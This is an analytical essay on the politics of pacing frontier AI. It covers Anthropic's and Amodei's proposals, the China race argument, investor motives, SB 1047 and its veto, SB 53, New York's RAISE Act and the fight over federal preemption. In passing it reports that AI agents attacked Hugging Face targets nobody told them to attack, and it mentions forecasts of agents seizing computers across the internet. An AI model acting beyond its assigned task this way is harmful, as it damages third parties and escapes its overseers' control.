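Anthropic's position has made open-weights supporters more suspicious. Anthropic didn't sign a July 2026 open letter defending open models (Willison, 2026). Three days later, Amodei published a separate statement saying that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. But he warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's.

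One reply is that a law could require tests before release and leave developers alone afterwards. This deals with the problem of control, but slowing development creates another. If closed laboratories slow down and open developers don't, open models will eventually reach the frontier, and the slowdown will stop working unless its limits also cover open models. Investors in open models are right to expect pressure for such limits, even if Anthropic sincerely opposes a ban.

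### China

Trump gave the shortest version of the China argument when he rejected a slowdown: "Whoever wins AI wins." The strength of this argument depends heavily on how bad a Chinese lead would be. For example, if slowing down lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point but raised the chance that China takes the lead by 20 points, a catastrophe would have to be more than 20 times as bad as a Chinese lead for the slowdown to be worthwhile.

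Someone who thinks that a catastrophe could kill most of humanity may find that easy to accept. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, probably would not. "Nothing else would matter" if China led, he said, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

Critics of this argument disagree about how far ahead the United States is. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, and concludes that extra speed doesn't produce a lasting lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the West can slow down without losing its lead because China is too far behind. Abiri's figures predate the models of 2026, so the gap may have widened since. If it is still small, that also supports the argument against slowing down, because a country that is barely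 ahead can lose its lead by slowing down for a few months.

Amodei wants to slow American development and use chip export controls to keep China behind. The New Indian Express tests this plan against a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The result depends on the gap between the countries, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether there is a prize to win. Both countries may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the other speeds up to overtake it.

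The newspaper thinks Amodei's plan assumes this last situation. In the model, the country behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is cut. Sharing evidence about AI accidents with Beijing could therefore matter more than export controls. The Future of Life Institute campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, so its model deserves a careful check. But the conclusion doesn't obviously favour its side, since a Chinese government that remained unafraid would be a good reason not to slow down.

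Checking that China was keeping a promise would also be difficult. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which they couldn't. Amodei compares his proposed speed limit to the American-Soviet SALT arms treaties, but those limited missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Inspectors inside American companies could see the difference, but China would have to admit inspectors too.

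The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto. That reaction doesn't suggest that China thinks a slowdown would benefit it. But the plan includes export controls, so the newspaper would probably have attacked it even if China welcomed a slowdown.

The China argument is much weaker against the July letter than against Amodei's September essay. Developing ways to verify an agreement slows AI development only slightly, and the United States wouldn't have to slow down until China agreed to do the same. The two countries have already agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

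### Whether the risk is speculative

Much of Andreessen's June 2023 essay, as Gordon describes it, concerns censorship. Andreessen argued that limits on what AI may say would lead to demands for more and more limits. He may be right, but this has no bearing on whether an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control.

A better version of the argument starts from uncertainty about the risk. Researchers' estimates change greatly with the wording of the question, and nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. The drawbacks of a rule are much easier to see. A cautious government might therefore wait until AI has done serious damage and then regulate whatever caused it, as governments have done with many other products.

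Waiting for a first accident is reasonable when society can recover from it, but not when it kills the people who were supposed to learn from it. Soares compares AI to a bridge that the authorities would close immediately if experts disagreed over whether its chance of collapsing was 2 percent or 90 percent. But engineers can calculate the loads on a bridge and study many earlier collapses, while AI researchers have no comparable record. Closing one bridge is also a much smaller loss than giving up years of medical progress.

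The Hugging Face incident supports only part of the researchers' case. It showed that AI agents can attack targets nobody told them to attack. But the damage was small, so Amodei is extrapolating when he worries that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with the same faults could take control of computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That period runs from March to September 2027. He predicted what agents could be capable of, and safeguards might prevent an attack, so the lack of one by then would not prove him wrong, though sceptics will probably say it does. A fairer test would check in secure conditions whether the agents of 2027 have the ability he describes.

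Amodei also thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made "little sense". He argues that the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, and compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He expects an extra year or two to be much more useful now. If so, people who dismissed the risk could have been right to oppose the 2023 pause even though the risk was real. Supporters of the pause could answer that laws and treaties also take years to prepare, and that governments didn't need better models to begin.

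### The researchers' case

According to the July letter, each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, wrote that no single developer is willing to stop, so they must coordinate. The earlier calculation of investors' incentives gives this argument some support.

Sacks has the best reply, which is that if OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier, they can slow it down themselves. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks in the summer of 2026. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone is therefore false.

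A weaker version of the claim still holds, because a two-year slowdown would set a company back much more than a two-week pause. In the earlier example, a leader that halved its speed would lose a six-month lead within a year. OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to slow down together, but Google, Meta and others would then have the same opportunity to catch up. A law could bind all the American companies, but lawmakers would still have to deal with competition from China.

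Even if the market provides too little safety, a particular law may not provide more. The July letter admits that the tools for pacing AI don't yet exist. In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how far AI may improve itself without humans, and a wider power to control the pace of development. A regulator could start on the first three fairly soon, because companies already do versions of them. The last two require someone to measure the speed of AI progress accurately enough to enforce a limit, even though companies have a reason to disguise it.

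Researchers who build frontier models also face the objection that they add to the competition they complain about. Amodei partly accepts it. He says that Anthropic can do more to raise safety standards if it leads the industry, but that leading also speeds the industry up. He believes the overall effect is good because other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that rivals also copy its speed, and that even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. Anthropic's strategy would be very hard to justify without Amodei's belief that the right choices can make the risks very small, but according to thezvi he asserts this more than he argues for it.

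### Are calls for pacing self-serving?

Amodei published his September essay when investors expected Anthropic to sell shares to the public within weeks. Burry thought he wrote it because of the coming sale. If Burry was right, we would expect Amodei to have had little interest in regulation before the sale approached, and the essay to have made the shares more valuable.

The first prediction fails because Amodei asked the Senate for a system of testing and auditing in 2023, long before the listing. The share sale could still explain why he made a stronger demand in September 2026. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier, so the timing fits sincere alarm equally well.

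The essay's effect on the value of the shares is less clear, but it could have helped in at least three ways. A company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful also tells investors that it is powerful. A few days before, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had made a similar accusation, saying that AI laboratories emphasised security problems because they planned to sell security products. A slowdown might also protect Anthropic's lead, or spare it some of the cost of the race. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch.

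But Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was also preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Slower progress would delay revenue from that market, and the company would still owe the roughly $900 billion it has promised suppliers. Some customers were already nervous. Hornstein wrote that the effect of the pledges on the share offerings was unclear, which fits the evidence on both sides.

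Employees of Google and Meta made up 253 of the 1,134 people who signed in July, or 22 percent. Both companies have been public for many years, so these employees had no coming share sale to promote. One of them, the Google engineer O'Callahan (2026), wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the danger were real.

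Anthropic's staff were still about five times as likely to sign as Google's. Burry could attribute this to the shares they would soon be able to sell. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, and its chief executive had signed. Comparing colleagues with large and small shareholdings, as proposed earlier, could help separate these explanations.

The details of the law Anthropic wants may reveal more than its timing. A draft bill that Anthropic had offered to members of Congress later leaked, and thezvi, in *AI #191*, described it as similar to the proposed FRONTIER Act but weaker. This doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic wants the strictest possible rules to crush its competitors. Anthropic may want some regulation while limiting its own costs, or it may have thought a weaker bill had a better chance of passing.

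The evidence doesn't support Burry's claim that the calls for pacing are mainly a way to sell shares, but it can't rule out that financial interest influenced their timing or content. The same suspicion applies to opponents of pacing, since Nvidia sells the chips that companies need for the race and Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in companies that a rule could slow down. Karpf accepts that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he doesn't want Amodei to decide how fast AI develops. Karpf's criticism is better than Burry's because it would apply even to a chief executive with perfect motives.

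### Does regulation drive investment away?

Andreessen and Horowitz's fear for start-ups has some support. Jia and colleagues found that early-stage European deals fell 34 percent relative to those in the United States after the GDPR. They subtracted the change in US venture investment from the change in the EU over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both places equally, such as a worldwide technology boom.

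That figure compares European deals with American ones, so Europe may have lost less than a third of its deals. Suppose Europe and the United States each had 100 deals before the law, and 20 then moved from Europe to the United States. Europe would have 80 and the United States 120, so European deals would have fallen by a third relative to American ones. But Europe would have lost only a fifth of its deals, and the total would be unchanged. Some such movement is plausible, because American investors in particular withdrew from newer European ventures.

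The comparison also assumes that nothing else affected investment differently in the two places. The United States cut its corporate tax rate at the start of 2018, which could have raised American investment and made Europe's relative decline look larger. But the GDPR also applies to American companies with European customers. If it discouraged investment in them too, the comparison understates its effect.

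The study is good evidence that a broad rule can reduce investment in young companies, but even a perfect estimate of that effect would be of little use in judging a frontier AI rule that exempts them. It also measures the cost of the GDPR but not the value of the privacy people gained, so it can't show whether the law was worth having.

Abiri claims the opposite, that investment flows toward regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. The GDPR fits this claim poorly, since it gave the whole EU a single set of rules and early-stage investment still fell in relative terms. The claim may be more accurate when the alternative to a rule is unpredictable lawsuits. Baker's comment that outside evaluators could limit liability suggests that some investors see it this way.

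Share prices could provide a more direct test. In an event study, researchers measure how affected companies' shares move, relative to the rest of the market, after unexpected news about a law. The 2024 veto of California's SB 1047 would be a natural case, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price then. Google, Meta and Microsoft earned most of their money from other products, so even a large change in the value of their AI work might have been hard to detect.

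Wall Street's response in September 2026 is even weaker evidence of what a binding rule would cost. Asianet Newsable reported that the analyst Dan Ives thought the debate wouldn't change companies' plans to spend trillions of dollars on AI, and that Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management thought competition was too intense for the calls to make much difference. Investors who don't expect a slowdown have no reason to sell their shares, however much they think one would cost.

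## Bills as case studies: the EU AI Act, SB 1047 and what followed

Fights over particular bills show what investors and researchers will accept more clearly than general arguments about regulation do, because a bill has to specify who must comply and whom the state can sue, details that a general argument can leave out.

An early dispute arose in late 2023, as the European Union was finishing its AI Act. Mistral, a French start-up with American venture money, and Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, wanted the law to regulate uses of AI but exempt foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy sided with the start-ups and proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding rules. Prominent AI researchers urged binding rules.

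In December, each side got part of what it wanted. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, with lighter duties for most open models. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations must also test for serious risks and reduce them, even if the weights are open. Days later, Andreessen Horowitz led a €385 million investment in Mistral. The firm had probably agreed to the terms earlier, but the new law evidently didn't make it withdraw.

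### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener published an outline of his California bill in September 2023 and introduced it the following February. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it and the computing cost more than $100 million. The bill also covered companies that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune someone else's covered model, which means training it further on new data.

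The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The same thresholds applied to an AI system that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers had duties at several stages:

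- Before training a model, they had to secure it against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and publish a safety protocol describing their tests and safeguards.
- Before releasing it, they had to test whether it could cause a critical harm. They could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained.
- From 2026 they had to hire an independent auditor every year. They also had to send the state attorney general an annual statement of compliance, signed by a senior officer.
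- They had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation harmed people or property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, that is at most $10 million and then $30 million, which is small next to $500 million of damage. But the attorney general could also seek damages, and a court could order the developer to stop. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would consider the quality of its safety protocol and how it compared with those of similar companies.

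### Who took which side

The bill attracted little opposition at first. In February 2024 Wiener said he had expected people to start yelling at him but nobody had, as Albergotti reported in *The brewing storm over California’s AI bill* (2024). The state Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*.

By the end of June, Andreessen Horowitz had launched a website with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young start-ups, had gathered founders' signatures on its own letter. The table draws on the participants' letters and on reports by Albergotti and VentureBeat.

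| Who | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Liability and compliance costs would hurt start-ups and open models |
| Y Combinator | Against | Developers might go to jail, and vague terms might cover ordinary software |
| OpenAI | Against | Congress should regulate frontier AI, and a state law would drive talent away |
| Meta | Against | The bill would discourage developers from releasing open models |
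| Anthropic | Against the July text, mildly favourable after amendments | The state should punish actual catastrophes and leave the choice of safeguards to companies |
| Elon Musk | For | Governments should regulate AI like other products that may endanger the public |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell | For | Catastrophic risks are close, and the bill is the "bare minimum" |
| Yann LeCun | Against | Fears of catastrophe are premature, and acting on them could harm open research |
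| Fei-Fei Li | Against | The bill would have serious unintended consequences across the country |
| Andrew Ng | Against | The law should regulate applications, not a general-purpose technology |
| More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies | For | Powerful models could help people build biological weapons or attack infrastructure |

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which is evidence against the charge that the bill was regulatory capture. If it had mainly protected the largest AI companies, they should have welcomed it. Anthropic and Musk's xAI might still have expected some advantage over those three, though they would have had to follow the same rules.

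Founders were also divided. Ari Kagan, co-founder of the AI toolmaker Momentum, told lawmakers that SB 1047 was needed to prevent an AI disaster like Chernobyl, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom*.

The employees sent their letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September. Those still working at OpenAI or Google were publicly contradicting their employer. According to VentureBeat, LeCun blamed the supporters' views on inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps in AI would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". That may describe some young engineers, but it doesn't describe Hinton, who endorsed the letter and no longer had an employer.

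Ng's objection was more fundamental, because it applied to any law that regulates models. But rules on applications do little to stop someone from building a weapon with AI, because that person will ignore them. Anthropic (2024) made a related point in its July letter to a legislative committee. A court wouldn't blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on its laptop, since the manufacturer couldn't have prevented it, but an AI developer can train its system to refuse to help. How reliably developers can do this was, and is, a technical question, and Ng's side could reasonably be more pessimistic about it.

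Other Californian AI bills of 2024 met much less resistance. According to KQED's *AI Regulation Still in the Mix as California Legislature Returns to Session*, technology industry groups supported a bill requiring labels on political advertisements made with AI, and another against misleading election messages. The industry therefore did not oppose all AI regulation, but these bills put most of their costs on political campaigns rather than on developers, who had little to lose by supporting them.

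### The financial ties each side alleged

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wrote that venture capitalists naturally want to avoid regulation of their products, and that nobody should confuse their interests with the public's. Dan Hendrycks said venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill whatever it contained. According to Goldman, Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, wrote "EA just doing EA things" in response to a list of the bill's supporters with links to effective altruism, including groups that Jaan Tallinn had funded.

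Many of the alleged ties were real. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) stated in its 2 August letter to Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms. The firm had invested in Li's start-up, World Labs, and her critics thought she should have mentioned this when she attacked the bill. Hendrycks had shares in an AI company and gave them up after opponents called them a conflict of interest. The fund affiliated with his nonprofit was one of the bill's three official sponsors.

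But these ties don't reliably predict who supported what. Tallinn had backed both Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute, but when Anthropic asked for amendments, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, accused it of trying to "gut" the bill. Albergotti found this remarkable, and it is evidence against the idea that Tallinn's money made the two organisations take the same position. Li's tie to Andreessen Horowitz could have influenced her, but LeCun and Ng opposed the bill too, and sceptical researchers could decide that a model-level rule was a bad idea without an investor's influence.

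### Disputed claims and the text of the bill

The Y Combinator letter claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was false even before the amendments, when the bill required a senior officer to certify the company's safety measures under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a mistaken prediction made in good faith is not perjury. Lovely also called the claim flatly untrue in *Lies and deception*.

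Andreessen Horowitz was more careful. Its *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator could mean jail for perjury, which was fair if the misrepresentation was deliberate. The firm added in its August letter that officers would have to swear to vague estimates of risk, so their lawyers would make them list every conceivable danger, making the statements useless. That was a good reason to change the provision. Later that month, the legislature replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

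Wiener said SB 1047 didn't cover start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz replied that even early-stage AI companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training. As evidence, the firm cited start-ups that had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the bill counted the cost of each model separately, and a company can raise that much without spending it all on one model.

The firm also objected to the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which did not yet have a minimum cost. Its letter named only three models trained with at least that many operations, from Google, Meta and probably OpenAI. If 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, as the bill's main thresholds imply, a start-up would have had to spend about $30 million on fine-tuning to be covered. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum.

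The letter was stronger where it anticipated Ball's objection to fixed computing thresholds. It cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1 times a year. At that rate, developers go from 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about ten months. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not removed the $100 million minimum, so the bill would never have covered a model merely because computing had become cheap.

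Wiener was therefore right about nearly all start-ups, except the few that succeed in building frontier models. Those few matter most to a venture firm, so Andreessen Horowitz had a financial interest in the threshold. That interest was much narrower than the interest of the "startups and small businesses" the firm claimed to defend.

SB 1047 let the attorney general sue before a catastrophe occurred, although Wiener wrote in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". That same month Anthropic, which was trying to improve the bill rather than kill it, complained that the state could seek large penalties before any harm. Even the final text allowed penalties for an imminent threat and let the attorney general ask a court to intervene earlier.

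**Open weights.** The bill that the California Legislature passed required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, as Wiener had said in answer to the shutdown objection. But before releasing a model, a developer also had to consider what others might do to it, including removing its safeguards, and couldn't release it if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

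This would have been much harder for Meta than for OpenAI. A company that sells access to a closed model can block a dangerous user, while a developer of open weights has to get the decision right before release. Supporters could answer that open releases therefore need more care. But the opponents were right that the bill burdened open models more than closed ones, even though many opponents complained about the wrong provision.

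Y Combinator predicted that companies would leave California to escape SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. The bill's definition of a developer mentions neither location nor business in California. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the law would therefore not apply outside the state, and that it would also unconstitutionally burden interstate trade. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to rule on these arguments.

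### What Anthropic's amendments won and cost

In its letter of 23 July, Anthropic said it would support the bill only if the legislature made all the changes it requested. It wanted the state to require companies to publish safety protocols and be honest about them, but to let each company decide what its protocol contained. Under this proposal, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if a bad protocol had contributed to it. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text that the legislature passed.

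| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, penalise only missing or false protocols and imminent catastrophes | Largely won, but the attorney general could still seek court orders early |
| Make the quality of the protocol count in deciding liability | Won |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, the planned regulator | Won, but an existing agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove criminal penalties | Won |
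| Remove rules on the pricing of computing and AI models | Won |
| Set a minimum for fine-tuning of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly won, with a minimum of $10 million |
| Drop the duty of cloud providers to identify large customers | Lost |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Lost |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Lost |

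Anthropic distrusted detailed standards partly because its leaders had spent months writing their own safety policy, then found many ambiguities in it when they first applied it to a product. A new agency that had never built a frontier model would probably make worse mistakes. Anthropic also thought its approach should appeal to honest sceptics, who could choose "at their own peril" not to guard against risks they didn't believe in.

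Companies would also endanger other people, and victims might recover little afterwards because of the judgment-proof problem: a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. Tegmark similarly objected that it was incongruous to put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent and then fine companies only afterwards. This was a little unfair to Anthropic, which accepted action against imminent catastrophes, but an imminent catastrophe is much harder to recognise without a regulator whose job is to look for one.

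Supporters of the bill lost that regulator and most of the power to punish a careless company before anyone was hurt. In return they got a letter to Newsom, dated 21 August, in which Anthropic (2024) said the new bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that it wasn't certain. Anthropic described the bill as halfway between the original and what it had asked for. The letter was useful to Wiener because a company that the law would cover had called the burden feasible, but it was well short of a campaign for the bill.

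The amendments won over almost none of the bill's other public opponents. OpenAI sent a letter opposing the bill on the same day that Anthropic sent its letter. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision. He agreed with OpenAI's main demand, that Congress should act, and said he probably wouldn't have proposed the bill if Congress had done so. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments were substantial, but still thought the bill's basic design was wrong.

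Anthropic blamed some of this opposition on the bill's supporters, who it thought had underestimated the harm of burdensome side provisions until very late in the process. This may be correct, and an earlier compromise might have worked better. But opponents might equally have found other reasons to oppose the bill. By August many had already spent weeks campaigning against it, and withdrawing would have been awkward.

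### The votes and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener's office reported that the Assembly passed the amended bill 49–15 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and that the Senate then approved the changes 29–9 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). In May, only one senator had voted against a stricter version. The amendments can hardly have caused the eight additional votes against the bill, so the opposition campaign, which had recruited Nancy Pelosi by then, is a better explanation.

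Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a company used a model in a risky setting, and would have applied strict standards to a large model even when it did something trivial. But he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

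Investors feared that the bill would cover too many small developers, while Newsom objected that it left out small models. His reasoning implies almost the opposite of what investors had asked for, since regulating cheaper models would hardly protect start-ups. Newsom also began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he had a local industry to protect, as the French government did with Mistral. His message doesn't make clear how much this mattered to him.

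Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill's 29 votes in the Senate would have been enough, but its 49 in the Assembly were five short.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had been among the bill's loudest critics. In December, Brice (2024) reported in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* that Casado thought venture capitalists should have a voice in the debate but shouldn't drive it, because they are biased. Casado admitted that he had been driving it in this case, and he hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future.

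Casado said this after winning, when it was easy to say, and he did not change his mind about the bill. He called it the worst of the hundreds of AI proposals in American legislatures because it made developers liable, which he saw as a break with 30 to 40 years of software policy. Leaving the debate to academics wouldn't settle it, since Hinton and Bengio would give policymakers very different advice from Li. Casado's firm has since stayed in the debate by helping to fund Leading the Future.

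### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which his office presented as a way to write companies' voluntary commitments into law. He had described SB 1047 in much the same way. But while SB 53 required large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, it didn't, unlike the earlier bill, forbid them to release a dangerous model or make them liable for a catastrophe.

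Legislators loosened SB 53 further before passing it. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed a provision letting the attorney general change who was covered, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

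New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the Assembly, changed in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which is also mainly a disclosure law.

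| Law or bill | Main duties | Threshold | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test for and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Take reasonable care, hire auditors, and withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million per model | Penalties of up to 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent, plus damages |
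| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report most serious incidents within 15 days | 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with no new liability for a catastrophe |
| RAISE Act, as rewritten | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

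A developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $600 million under the EU AI Act, 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $100 million to train could have owed $10 million in penalties, before any damages.

SB 53 closely resembles half of what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. It requires companies to publish safety plans and be honest about them, and gives them 15 days to report incidents, a deadline Anthropic had earlier sought without success. But it leaves out Anthropic's proposal that a company share liability if its bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that with transparency alone, companies could announce very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. By that standard, SB 53 is incomplete. Anthropic may have backed it anyway because it was the law that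 California could pass.

### Which changes moved which actors

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, that it could miss small but dangerous models, can't explain why he signed SB 53. Both use the same computing threshold, and SB 53's revenue threshold makes its heaviest duties even less likely to cover such models. The main changes were to the duties and the liability. Hochul's demands in New York also suggest that the duties mattered more than which models were covered, since she too accepted disclosure but wanted the ban on risky releases removed.

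Anthropic became more supportive of SB 1047 after the legislature narrowed the state's power to act before a catastrophe. It accepted liability that OpenAI and the investors rejected, so its concern was apparently not the cost of the rules in general. Anthropic already had a detailed safety policy, so it could also expect to do better in court than a rival without one. But the law was meant to encourage companies to adopt such policies.

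The August amendments did not visibly soften Andreessen Horowitz's opposition, as they should have if the firm had mainly feared jail for founders and high costs for small developers. Casado's comments suggest that he cared more about developers' liability, which the amendments kept. The firm may also have expected its best start-ups to outgrow any exemption, or thought that it was winning and had no need to compromise. The earlier model of incentives is not enough to tell these explanations apart without knowledge of what the firm's partners said in private.

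The researchers changed their positions least. Hinton and Bengio still supported SB 1047 after amendments removed its proposed regulator, which makes sense if they thought a weak law was much better than none. LeCun objected to the beliefs behind the bill, and Ng objected to regulating models at all, so changing a threshold could not have satisfied either of them. Li, who had offered to work with Wiener on revisions, is the one prominent academic opponent a different bill might have won over.

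These are very few cases, and they aren't independent. Wiener wrote two of the bills, and Newsom decided on both. New York copied much of SB 53, so Hochul's choice only weakly confirms Newsom's. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, California removed the liability, the audits and the ban on risky releases all at once, and Newsom also had a report from experts he had chosen. Any of these could have persuaded him to sign SB 53. Europe passed a law with heavy penalties and a duty to reduce risks, so investor opposition doesn't always defeat such a law.

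Public positions are also part of the bargaining. Anthropic had a reason to sound reluctant in July 2024, when it was asking for concessions, and OpenAI could oppose a state law in the hope of a lighter federal one. A legislature could get better evidence of which provisions matter to each lobbyist by changing one at a time and asking for new positions after each change, but legislators usually trade several provisions at once because they want to pass a bill.

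## The fight over federal law, 2025–2026

Opponents of state AI laws can fight each bill separately, as they did with SB 1047, or persuade Congress to block them all at once. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, so a single federal law would save companies a lot of lobbying. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

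Much of the dispute is about what would replace the state laws. A moratorium blocks them without replacing them. A ceiling replaces them with federal rules that no state may exceed, while a floor sets a federal minimum and lets states go further. Between the summer of 2025 and the end of 2026, the leading proposal in Congress changed from a moratorium to a ceiling, and its Democratic sponsor then began turning it into a floor.

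### Two defeats in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the moratorium.

AI safety groups opposed it, but they were a small part of the opposition. Others objected for reasons that didn't depend on whether AI could cause human extinction. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress because they wanted to keep enforcing existing state laws, such as those against deepfakes. Seventeen Republican governors objected too. Child-safety groups wanted states to be free to regulate chatbots that talk to children. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect a state law that stops people from using AI to imitate musicians' voices. Josh Hawley, a populist Republican senator from Missouri,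 distrusted large technology companies.

Blackburn negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate. They agreed on a five-year moratorium that exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not burden AI too heavily. She soon decided that this condition made the exemptions too weak and withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

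That margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. The Republicans' failure to keep the moratorium in the budget bill is a better sign of its weakness, since they held 53 of the 100 seats and needed only a simple majority to pass the bill.

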